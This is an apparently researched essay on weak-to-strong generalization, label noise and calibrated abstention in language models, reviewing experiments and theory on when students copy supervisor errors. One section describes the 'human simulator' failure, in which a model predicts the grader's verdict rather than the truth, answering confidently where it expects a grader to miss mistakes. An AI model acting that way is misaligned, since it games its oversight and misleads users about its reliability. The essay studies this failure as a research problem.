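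| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, yes-or-no labels | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles, best next move | near 0% with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% |

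In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap between themselves and a given supervisor. Fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some students play worse than they did without any fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues found the same effect with images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, got 56.6% of test photographs right. A modern vision model got 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so with AlexNet's labels it achieved 42% of the improvement over AlexNet that it achieved with correct labels.

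### Signs of copying

A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. The students in these experiments often agreed noticeably more than that, so they must have copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, even though they had more capacity to imitate.

Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the labels. It had seen each example at most once, so it was learning the kinds of mistakes the supervisor makes rather than memorising individual examples.

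Stopping early helps only if the developer can tell when to stop. On the language datasets, stopping when accuracy on the supervisor's labels peaked recovered 10 percentage points less of the gap than stopping when true accuracy peaked. Toner and Storkey had found that noisy held-out labels work well for deciding when to stop, but their labels did not come from a weaker model. When the held-out labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, a student that copies those mistakes scores higher.

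Two standard remedies for label noise did little. Generalized cross-entropy performed no better than ordinary cross-entropy. Training only on the 5% to 20% of labels that the supervisor was most confident about helped when about 60% of the supervisor's labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

### Letting the student trust itself

The best remedy on the language datasets was an extra term in the loss that strengthens the student's own opinion. With this *confidence loss*, the training target for each question becomes

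(1 − α) · (supervisor's probability) + α · (student's verdict).

The verdict is 1 if the student's current probability is above a cut-off, and 0 otherwise. For the largest students, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

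Under this formula, a student can overrule its supervisor. Let s be the supervisor's probability that an answer is right, and take α = 0.75 and a cut-off of 0.5. If the student's own probability is above the cut-off, its target is 0.75 + 0.25s, which is at least 0.75 even when the supervisor is certain that the answer is wrong. If the student's probability is below the cut-off, the target is 0.25s, which is at most 0.25.

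The confidence loss can help abstention, but it also weakens the correction of hallucinations, as do other losses that discount labels contradicting a confident prediction. It also leaves the student with no probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, so a student with an abstention threshold of 0.75 would answer practically every question on which it leans towards "right". A developer could reverse the formula to recover s, but s is the supervisor's opinion, including its errors.

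The cut-off is also hard to set. Burns and colleagues chose it so that half of each batch counted as "right", which suited their balanced datasets. For other data, they suggest estimating that share from the supervisor's predictions. But a strict reward model such as AceMath-7B-RM would pass only 43% of the answers from a student that is right 70% of the time, so a cut-off based on that figure would push the student to reject many of its right answers.

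### Predictable and unpredictable errors

Two supervisors with the same error rate can have very different effects on a student. Burns and colleagues showed this with SciQ's school science questions. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for each question. The supervisors could use only some of the features, while the students could use all of them, so a student could reproduce anything its supervisor did.

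These students barely improved on their supervisors. When the researchers instead trained students on correct labels with enough random flips to match the supervisor's accuracy, the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third test, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student reached roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had corrected the random errors but copied the systematic ones.

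In a more extreme test, every prompt included a sentence that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's opinion, which made the supervisor's errors trivially easy to predict. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

They also built several sets of labels with equal error rates by choosing which correct labels to flip. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the students learned the errors quickly. When they flipped labels at random, the students often kept improving throughout training.

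One of the label sets comes close to boundary-consistent noise, because the flipped labels were those on which the ceiling model was least confident. Burns and colleagues plot its results but do not discuss them separately. Even a student that copied all of these errors might lose little accuracy. If a fifth of the labels were flipped and the ceiling model was right on 60% of those questions, a student that gave the opposite answer to each would be right on 40% of them, and its overall accuracy would be 4 points below the ceiling model's. In abstention training, these are the questions on which it is least clear whether the model should answer or decline.

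### Errors that the student cannot represent

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) explain exactly why a simple kind of student removes some of its supervisor's errors and keeps others. This student can output only weighted sums of a fixed set of features, and it minimises the average squared difference between its outputs and its labels.

For honesty labels, the true value on each question is the success probability η, and the supervisor's marks average η̄. The supervisor's error on that question is therefore e = η̄ − η, and ‖e‖² is the average of e² over all questions.

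1. With enough labels, the student outputs the function closest to η̄ among those it can represent. This is the *projection* of η̄, written Pη̄.
2. If the student can represent η exactly, then Pη = η, and its remaining error is Pη̄ − η = Pe.
3. The part of the error that the student can represent, Pe, is at right angles to the rest, e − Pe. By Pythagoras's theorem, ‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖e − Pe‖².
4. The student's gain over its supervisor is therefore ‖e‖² − ‖Pe‖² = ‖e − Pe‖².

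The gain is the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student cannot represent. The student copies the rest in full. If the student also cannot represent part of η, and that part has average square A, the gain is smaller by A and can be negative.

Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This happens, for instance, if the supervisor's error has one component of size 4 and another of size 1, and A = 2. A student that can't represent the large component has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that can't represent the small component has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisor's.

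Determining which case applies requires correct labels, not just unlabelled questions. In another of their examples, the supervisor's predictions are the same in two possible worlds, and so are the student's, but the student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other.

If the supervisor flips each label with probability f, the shift from η to η̄ is e = f · (1 − 2η). Any student that can represent η and a constant can also represent this shift, so by the identity it averages out the scatter of individual flips but learns the shift exactly.

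This is compatible with the SciQ experiment, in which students overcame random flips. Accuracy depends only on whether the student's probability is above or below one half, and one half is the only threshold that symmetric flips don't shift.

Boundary-consistent noise falls in between. Suppose the flip rate is 0.4 at η = 0.5 and falls linearly to zero at η = 0 and η = 1, and success probabilities are evenly spread. At t = 0.75, a student flexible enough to learn η̄ exactly would answer only when η is above 0.84. A student that can only learn a linear function of η removes 38% of the squared error and answers when η is above 0.81. The less flexible student comes closer to the right rule but still declines questions it should answer.

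### Other ways to filter errors

A student can also filter out its supervisor's errors by learning from a limited number of labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor and a student that are the same kind of linear model, trained in the same way. If the student has fewer labels than parameters, it can't reproduce its supervisor exactly. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that the student does better than the supervisor only when the number of labels is in a certain range. With too few labels, the student learns too little of the truth, and with too many, it also learns the supervisor's errors.

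In a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, adding more labels from a weaker model eventually eliminated the student's advantage. More labels also teach the student more about how the supervisor errs, so the usual advice to collect more grades when they are noisy doesn't always work. Zeinalpour and Najafi do find cases where extra labels help, with a student that has more features than its supervisor.

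Whether a student corrects its supervisor's errors also depends on what caused them. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses linear models trained with a penalty on large weights, which keeps a model from fitting noise. If the supervisor's penalty was too small, a student with a suitable penalty can reduce the resulting errors. If the supervisor's penalty was at or above the best value, the student cannot do better than the supervisor.

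They also describe a more hopeful case, in which the task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part shared with many other tasks. The supervisor learns only the easy part, while the student learns that part from the supervisor and keeps what it already knew about the hard part. This resembles a language model whose supervisor knows less science than the model does. But a supervisor that has not learned the hard part is less harmful than a grader that rejects half the right answers to hard questions, because those rejections train the student against what it knows.

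### When neighbours outvote a wrong label

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) objects to treating a weaker model's mistakes as noise. Such a model gives each question a fixed label, so the chance of error on that question is either 0 or 1. A wrong label, like a wrong answer key, breaks the assumption that the two error rates on a question add up to less than 1. Error rates between 0 and 1 make sense only as averages over questions that look alike to the student.

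Their own explanation starts from neighbours. Two questions might count as neighbours if one paraphrases the other, or if the student's internal representations of them are close. The theory makes two main assumptions:

- **Robustness.** The student usually gives a question the same label as its neighbours.
- **Expansion.** Any sufficiently large group of wrongly labelled questions has many correctly labelled neighbours with the same true label.

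A robust student that copied the wrong labels would also have to mislabel many neighbouring examples, which would raise its training loss, so it does better by ignoring the wrong labels.

Whether a student corrects its supervisor's errors depends on the student's representation. Lang and colleagues describe a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule perfectly by looking for those two words, and it learns nothing else. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of sentences improves on the rule and also does reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word.

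Supervisor errors are harder for the student to correct when they cluster near the knowledge boundary. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, a question with ten neighbours has one mislabelled neighbour on average, and the other nine are correct. If the same errors all fall within one sixth of the questions, 60% of the labels there are wrong. A question in that region has mostly mislabelled neighbours, so the majority label is wrong. The expansion assumption fails there, even though the overall error rate is still 10%.

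Robustness also helps less near the decision boundary. At a threshold of 0.75, questions with success probabilities of 0.74 and 0.76 need different labels, even though they may look almost identical to the student. Zhu, Ma and colleagues found such pairs in abstention data, with similar internal representations and opposite labels. A student made to treat similar questions alike would get one of each pair wrong.

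Labels on similar questions should help most with isolated errors on topics the student knows well. If an answer key lists the wrong capital for one country, the correct labels for a hundred other capitals will tend to outweigh the error. Labels on similar questions would not help if a grader rejected half the right answers in a whole branch of physics.

### When both models make the same mistake

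A student can correct its supervisor only where the two disagree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often pairs of language models make the same mistakes. They began with an existing score called *error consistency*:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. For two models that are each 90% accurate, c_exp = 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. If the observed share is 0.91, then k = 0.5. The paper's version of the score also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

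They then repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. This correlation fits the theory that a student gains when it does not share its supervisor's errors, though other differences between the tasks may explain part of it.

In another experiment, nine language models graded the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the answer key. Every grader gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

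If those accuracies also held for the free-form answers, Qwen2.5-72B must have accepted at least 51% of the smaller Qwen model's wrong answers and at least 33% of Llama's. Free-form questions are usually harder, so the true rates may be higher.

Shared mistakes are especially bad for abstention training because the supervisor marks the student's confident wrong answer as correct. The confidence loss can't help, since it strengthens the student's disagreements with the supervisor and here the two agree. Neighbouring questions may not help either if both models are wrong about the whole topic. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A better supervisor should make fewer errors, but the student may share a larger fraction of them.

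### Do models shrug off noise?

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, one of the two characters makes the optimistic argument that mistakes in human ratings should reduce an AI system's performance at most slightly. The character points out that a network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one.

The evidence comes from a 2017 paper by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. Simple counting explains much of the result. If there are 20 noisy labels for every clean one, and the noisy labels are drawn at random from the ten digits, a picture of a 3 gets the label "3" about three times in every 21 and each other digit about twice. The right label is still the most common, so a network that outputs the most common label is right.

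The paper also tested structured noise, in which the wrong labels favour digits that are easy to confuse. Accuracy stayed fairly high as long as the right label was the most common. When one wrong label became as common as the right one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%.

Sceptics in the forum debate say this result supports their view, because the network learned whichever label was most common, and a systematic error makes the wrong label the most common one. Optimists reply that a rater who is often wrong, but less than half the time, is also making a systematic error, and the network coped with that. Label noise did reduce accuracy somewhat even while the right label was still the most common, probably because data was limited.

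Neither reading applies to a strict abstention threshold. If 20 of every 21 honesty labels were coin tosses, η̄ would be (10 + η)/21, which ranges from 0.48 to 0.52. With enough data, a student could still tell which answers are more likely right than wrong, but at t = 0.75 it would never answer, even if it was always right.

A comment on the dialogue gives the standard reply to the optimists, which comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that predicts the ratings as well as possible must therefore predict the errors too. As a small example, if a string match rejects "physicist" whenever the key contains "physics", the student gets only the wrong label in those cases.

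Both sides also claim support from Burns and colleagues. One critic estimated from their graphs that a typical weak supervisor was right on about 60% of questions, and that the student agreed with about 90% of its right labels and 70% of its wrong ones. The student would then be wrong on 34% of all questions:

- 6%, where it rejected a right label (0.1 · 60%);
- 28%, where it agreed with a wrong label (0.7 · 40%).

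On this reading, copying was already the main obstacle to higher accuracy.

The student would have missed some of those questions anyway, because hard questions tend to be hard for both models. The ceiling lets us estimate roughly how many. A student that is 66% accurate and has recovered 25% of the gap must have a ceiling of 84%, so it would be wrong on 16% of questions even with correct labels. The weak labels would account for the other 18 of its 34 points of error. That is more than half, so copying does seem to matter, though less than the critic claims.

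Larger students copied fewer errors, which supports the optimists. The strongest evidence for the sceptics is a test in which the prompt included the supervisor's verdict and almost all the improvement disappeared. A real supervisor's errors are easier to predict than random label flips but harder to predict than errors given in the prompt. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting people because they learn from human writing, whereas the students in their experiments had never practised predicting small language models like their supervisors.

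### Predicting the verdict instead of the truth

Suppose two students are trained on a supervisor's honesty labels. The truthful one reports the success probability η, and the other reports the graded success probability η̄. They give the same number where the supervisor grades perfectly, but only the second student matches the labels where the supervisor errs. On average, training on these labels therefore never favours the truthful student and sometimes favours the other.

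A student that predicts the grader's verdict can have a much lower loss than a truthful one. If a question has η = 0.9 and the grader rejects 49% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, η̄ is 0.46. The average cross-entropy loss is then 1.29 for the truthful student and 0.69 for the one that predicts the verdict.

Burns and colleagues call this failure the "human simulator", following earlier theoretical work by Christiano and colleagues. A model trained to abstain that failed this way would say "I don't know" when it predicts that the supervisor will reject its answer, and would answer confidently when it predicts that the supervisor will miss a mistake.

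A first reply is that training doesn't necessarily produce the student with the lowest possible loss. A pretrained model may already have a good representation of which statements are true, but no detailed representation of this particular supervisor's habits. With limited training, it may be easier to use the existing representation than to learn those habits. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors fits this view.

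To predict how a supervisor will grade, a model has to guess what the supervisor knows and how it checks answers. If developers use varied supervisors and the model can't tell which one will grade it, wrong guesses will lose it points that it would have kept by answering truthfully. Varying the supervisors helps only if they make different mistakes. If they all tend to reject unusual wording or accept confident prose, the model can learn those habits without knowing which supervisor it faces.

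A model that has learned to copy errors may still hold better information internally. On a subset of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train linear probes on the models' internal states. The probes were 72% accurate on the original models and 78% accurate after the models were fine-tuned on a weak supervisor's labels, compared with 82% for models fine-tuned entirely on correct labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the models' internal states. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe also still ranked claims correctly after reinforcement learning had destroyed a model's honest behaviour. But Burns and colleagues' probes had to be trained on correct labels, which are hardest to get on the hardest questions.

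### Accuracy is a poor guide to abstention

Faulty answer keys can teach a student model to abstain even when its answers are accurate. If 29% of the keys in some field are wrong and the student can't tell which, it learns that its answers have at most a 71% chance of being marked right, even if they are all correct.

If the student calls an answer right whenever it gives that answer a more than 50% chance of being right, it judges all its answers correctly and recovers 100% of the performance gap. In Li and Cai's terms, it has also removed 71% of the supervisor's squared error. But if it answers only when that chance is at least 75%, it still never answers.

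The usual measures can't detect that a student's probabilities are all too low. Accuracy on two labels checks only whether each probability falls on the correct side of one half. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, uses AUC to calculate the performance gap recovered. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so it depends only on the order of the student's answers, which can be right even when every probability is too low.

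Calibration is closer to what abstention needs. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student's calibration error can't be far from its supervisor's if the two make similar predictions. For two labels, the calibration errors differ by at most

√(1 − e^(−d)),

where d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At d = 0.01, the limit is 10 percentage points. If the supervisor's probabilities are off by 25 points on average, a student that imitates it this closely must be off by at least 15. The student can escape a badly calibrated supervisor only by disagreeing with it, and disagreement can make calibration worse as well as better.

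In one experiment, small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families predicted which of two replies people had preferred as less harmful. More capable supervisors produced more accurate students, but as the supervisor grew, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose. Larger students also tended to have larger calibration errors. A developer who chose the supervisor that produced the most accurate student could therefore get less reliable probabilities, which would make the abstention rule worse.

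Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing abstention, and it used models that were small even in 2025. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement. The weak-to-strong runs by Goel and colleagues and the tests of trust functions measured gains in accuracy. None of these studies trained a student to say "I don't know" or penalized it more for a wrong answer than for an abstention, although other studies may have.

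## Can a model learn to abstain on hard questions without labels for them?

A model can partly learn to abstain on hard questions without labels for them. It can learn to report its confidence by training on easy questions, or on how often its own answers agree, and some of that skill carries over to other questions. But its confidence on hard questions is often too high, and a developer needs at least a few correct labels for those questions to notice.

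### Training only on easy questions

When labels on hard questions are unreliable, a developer can leave those questions out and train on easy ones. If the student then also does well on hard questions, researchers call it *easy-to-hard generalization*. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this with Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023. They gave it easy examples, hard examples or none, tested it on hard questions, and calculated

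(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none).

The result was usually between 70% and 100%, so easy examples were nearly as useful as hard ones. Hase and colleagues think a few examples of any difficulty draw out what the model already learned in pretraining.

They also compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones when some labels are wrong, assuming that hard questions have twice the error rate. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions gave better accuracy on hard questions. Real error rates may differ by much more than a factor of two, like the false rejection rates Gupta and Joshi report.

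The benefit shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science and mathematics, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

A later and more detailed test was less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))). They sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, then fine-tuned models on one level at a time. Accuracy improved mostly on neighbouring levels. When training and test difficulty were far apart, some models did worse than before fine-tuning.

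The two studies define "hard" differently. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures, such as school grade, but Kordi and colleagues found that such measures barely correlate with difficulty for models. A "hard" set in the study by Hase and colleagues could therefore have contained many questions that were easy for the model.

Training questions for abstention should be easy to label, but some should be hard for the model. If the model answers 95% of them correctly, 1,000 examples include only 50 failures, which is few to learn abstention from. The weak correlation between human and model difficulty helps here, because it suggests that the questions people find easy include many that a model gets wrong.

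Both studies measured accuracy, but a student that abstains needs its calibration to carry over to the hard questions. There is some evidence that it can. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to state its confidence by training only on mathematics problems. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA's factual questions, to about the level of leading models of the time, even though it answered very few of the questions correctly.

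Training can improve a model's confidence estimates and still leave large errors in them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a model trained with the squared-difference reward of Damani and colleagues. The model was underconfident on MATH-500, the easiest of three mathematics tests. On MinervaMath, a harder one, its average confidence was 23 points above its accuracy, and on a set of search-engine queries it was 52 points above. An extra round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning reduced the gap on a reasoning test from 29 points to 8, so part of the overconfidence comes from the training method.

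People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely. Suppose a student is right on 80% of its easy training questions, and its confidence moves only half as far from 0.8 as its success probability η does. On a question with η = 0.3, it reports a confidence of 0.55. This is above an abstention threshold of 0.5, so it answers and loses 0.4 points on average.

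A confidence cut-off chosen on easier questions has the same weakness. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* describes a test of a cut-off meant to keep the error rate on answered questions below 10%. The sample used to choose the cut-off had equal shares of easy, medium and hard school science questions, but half of the test questions were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. It never did so with a separate cut-off for each difficulty level, but choosing those cut-offs required correct labels at every level.

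### Using the model's own consistency

*Unsupervised elicitation* is an attempt to find out what a model believes without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called internal coherence maximization. It takes a set of claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others, and loses points for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem true. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or changes one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It usually keeps a change only if the score rises.

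An older method, contrast-consistent search, looks inside the model. It adds "Yes" and then "No" to each claim and records the model's internal state both times. A linear probe turns the two states into p⁺, the probability that "Yes" is correct, and p⁻, the probability that "No" is. Training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, but it also penalises justified doubt. The loss is 0.16 at p⁺ = 0.6 and p⁻ = 0.4, and 0 at p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, even if the model has a 60% chance of being right. Like mean absolute error, this loss rewards outputs of 0 or 1 instead of a calibrated probability that a developer could compare with a threshold of 0.75.

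On easier material, labels found by coherence can work as well as correct ones. Wen and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned models to judge solutions to GSM8K's word problems and answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both tasks resemble honesty labelling, because the model judges whether an answer is right. The method did no better than guessing on a task they designed to be impossible, where the "better" of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with mentioning the sun.

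*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this type succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well. This assumption is reasonable for school mathematics but doubtful for questions beyond the model's knowledge.

A model can also give the same wrong answer in sample after sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but at least as many consistent errors. All four types of error detection in the study had trouble with consistent errors. Adding information from a second model's internal state helped, because different models often repeat different errors. But Goel and colleagues found that models increasingly share their mistakes as they become more capable, so this remedy may become less effective.

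### A test with claims that have no right answer

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests easy-to-hard generalization and unsupervised elicitation under less favourable conditions. Its "impossible tasks" test mixes solutions to GSM8K problems with political value judgements, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect solutions very low ones, and political claims intermediate ones.

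The model was Llama 3.1 70B, without any training as an assistant. The methods included contrast-consistent search and a probe trained on an easy labelled dataset about which of two numbers is larger. Instead of internal coherence maximization, the experiments used a procedure that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. Earlier work had found that the two procedures produce about equally accurate labels.

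They measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones, and how much more confident it was about mathematics than politics. For the second measure, let V_M and V_P be the variances of the scores on mathematics and politics, and d the difference between the two averages. The relative confidence is

2V_M / (2V_M + 2V_P + d²).

It is near 100% if all political claims get the average mathematics score, and 50% if the two sets of scores are distributed identically.

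Some methods ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time, but none of the easy-to-hard or unsupervised methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the political and mathematics scores have the same average, a relative confidence of 60% means that the political scores are spread 82% as widely as the mathematics scores. The methods therefore classified political opinions as true or false with nearly as much confidence as arithmetic.

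A low value can also result from a large d. A blog post about the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that some methods had only learned to tell mathematics from politics, while others treated politics as ordinary fact. The procedure that reuses the model's own labels marked all politically liberal answers as correct.

For comparison, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels for the mathematical claims and a target of 0.5 for each political claim. The probe did well, so the model's internal state contained enough information to distinguish the two kinds of claim. But choosing those targets required knowing which claims have no answer, and a developer without labels for hard questions wouldn't know that.

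It is less clear how much this test applies to abstention. A hard physics question has a right answer, and a model may be less sure of it than of its views on gun laws. The researchers themselves call the mixture unrealistic. The probe's easy training was also very narrow, since it only involved comparing two numbers, so its failure doesn't rule out better results from thousands of varied trivia questions. I think the test is good evidence that these methods don't produce doubt on their own, but weak evidence about how they would rank hard factual questions.

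Two further tests used only mathematics and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In one, the model had to pick the correct solution from two, and the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the loss seems to depend on how much a distraction stands out to the model.

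The other test varied the share of correct solutions in the training set. Contrast-consistent search worked at least as well when every solution was wrong, but much worse when every solution was correct. A strong model's answers to ordinary questions are also nearly all correct.

### Adding a thousand correct labels

A developer can also use consistency for most of the training and buy a small number of correct labels. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, did this in two stages:

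1. For about 560,000 factual questions, sample 20 answers each and compute the share that agree in meaning with the model's most probable answer. Train the model to predict that share from the question alone.
2. For 1,000 of the questions, compute the share of sampled answers that are correct. Continue training the model to predict this share instead.

The table gives the chance, in percent, that the resulting confidence is higher for a question the model got right than for one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 50. The figures are averages over five datasets that also supplied training questions.

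| Model | Agreement among samples, no labels | 1,000 labels only | Both stages, 1,000 labels | Both stages, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.6 | 73.4 | 84.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.9 | 74.5 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.6 | 79.3 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.4 | 74.9 | 79.5 | 83.3 |

For the Qwen models, training on 1,000 labels after the first stage scored within 3 points of training on all 560,000. Llama 3 8B improved by only 2 points over using agreement among its samples. On five other datasets, Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.5 with both stages and 77.3 with the labels alone, so the benefit extended beyond familiar questions.

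The thousand labels required about 20,000 grades, because each label summarises 20 graded answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did the grading with an answer key. Ni and colleagues also used a fifth of each test set, or about 7,600 more labelled questions across the five datasets in the table, to choose the cut-off for turning confidence into yes-or-no decisions. Most of the questions come from Wikipedia, where answer keys are fairly reliable. The study therefore shows that a small number of labels can be enough, but not whether this holds where most available labels are bad.

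### When only the threshold is wrong

A few labels are enough if the student already ranks questions correctly, because the developer only has to find one number, the cut-off for abstaining. Menon and colleagues proved that boundary-consistent noise preserves the ranking but moves the cut-off.

If a student is trained on labels with 30% symmetric flips and the intended threshold is 0.75, the correct cut-off on the student's own scale is 0.6. The developer doesn't know this, but could test a cut-off of 0.6 by having experts grade one answer to each of 288 questions that the student scores near 0.6. If about 75% of the answers are right, with a margin of error of 5 points, the cut-off is in the right place. The grades can come from different questions because, if the student's ranking is correct, questions with the same score have the same success probability.

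In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026), as few as 50 labelled examples were often enough to adjust the confidence of models with up to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics. The method changes the confidence values but never reverses their order. However, an adjustment learned on one dataset did not always work on another, and sometimes it worked from one dataset to another but not the other way round.

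Guaranteeing a limit on the error rate takes more labels. To show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of a student's answers are wrong, a developer needs at least 29 graded answers, all correct, since 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05. For a limit of 1%, the minimum is 299. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports experiments on school science questions in which Llama 3.1 8B, under the 10% limit, could answer none of the questions with 25 labels, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. These limits apply to the average over all answered questions, so accuracy on the least certain answers can still be below the abstention threshold.

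### When the ranking is wrong

Changing the cut-off can't fix a wrong ranking. A student trained by a grader that is too strict on some problems can score a problem with η = 0.9 below one with η = 0.6. At λ = 3, answering the first gains 0.6 points on average and answering the second loses 0.6. If the cut-off is low enough for the student to answer the first problem, the student also answers the second, so with equal numbers of each, no single cut-off can average more than zero. Answering only the first kind would average 0.3 points per question.

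Real models differ in this respect even when their accuracy is similar. On the same school science questions, Gemma 3 4B was right 78% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 82%. Under the 10% error limit, Llama could answer 70% of the questions and Gemma only 29%, because Gemma's confidence poorly predicted which of its answers were right.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated on average and still not show which questions the model should decline. This would happen if the model reported its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Ni and colleagues tested a method called Thermometer, which lowers a model's confidence until it roughly matches its accuracy. Its average calibration error was 6 points, about the same as the 5 points of their own method, but it ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 59% of the time, compared with 84% for theirs.

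Labels can fix a poor ranking if the developer uses them to retrain the student, not just to move a cut-off. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, agreement among samples ranked answers little better than chance, at 55%. Both stages of Ni and colleagues' method together reached 82%, though only about 300 of the 1,000 labels would have come from that dataset. On TriviaQA, where agreement already scored 90%, the trained model scored 88%.

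A few labels are probably enough when the ranking error follows a simple pattern, such as overconfidence on one type of question. But they can't reveal a pattern missing from the labelled sample. For example, if the sample contained no physics, the labels wouldn't show that a grader was too strict in one branch of physics.

### What each approach assumes

| Approach | What it assumes | How it fails on hard questions |
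|---|---|---|
| Easy questions with clean labels | Confidence follows success probability in the same way on easy and hard questions | The student is overconfident and answers too often |
| The model's own consistency | The model's most coherent beliefs are true, and it is less coherent where it is ignorant | The student confidently repeats its mistakes, or learns some other distinction |
| A few clean labels, threshold only | The ranking is already right | No cut-off separates the questions to answer from the rest |
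| A few clean labels, retraining | The labelled sample contains every important kind of error | Errors of a missing kind remain |

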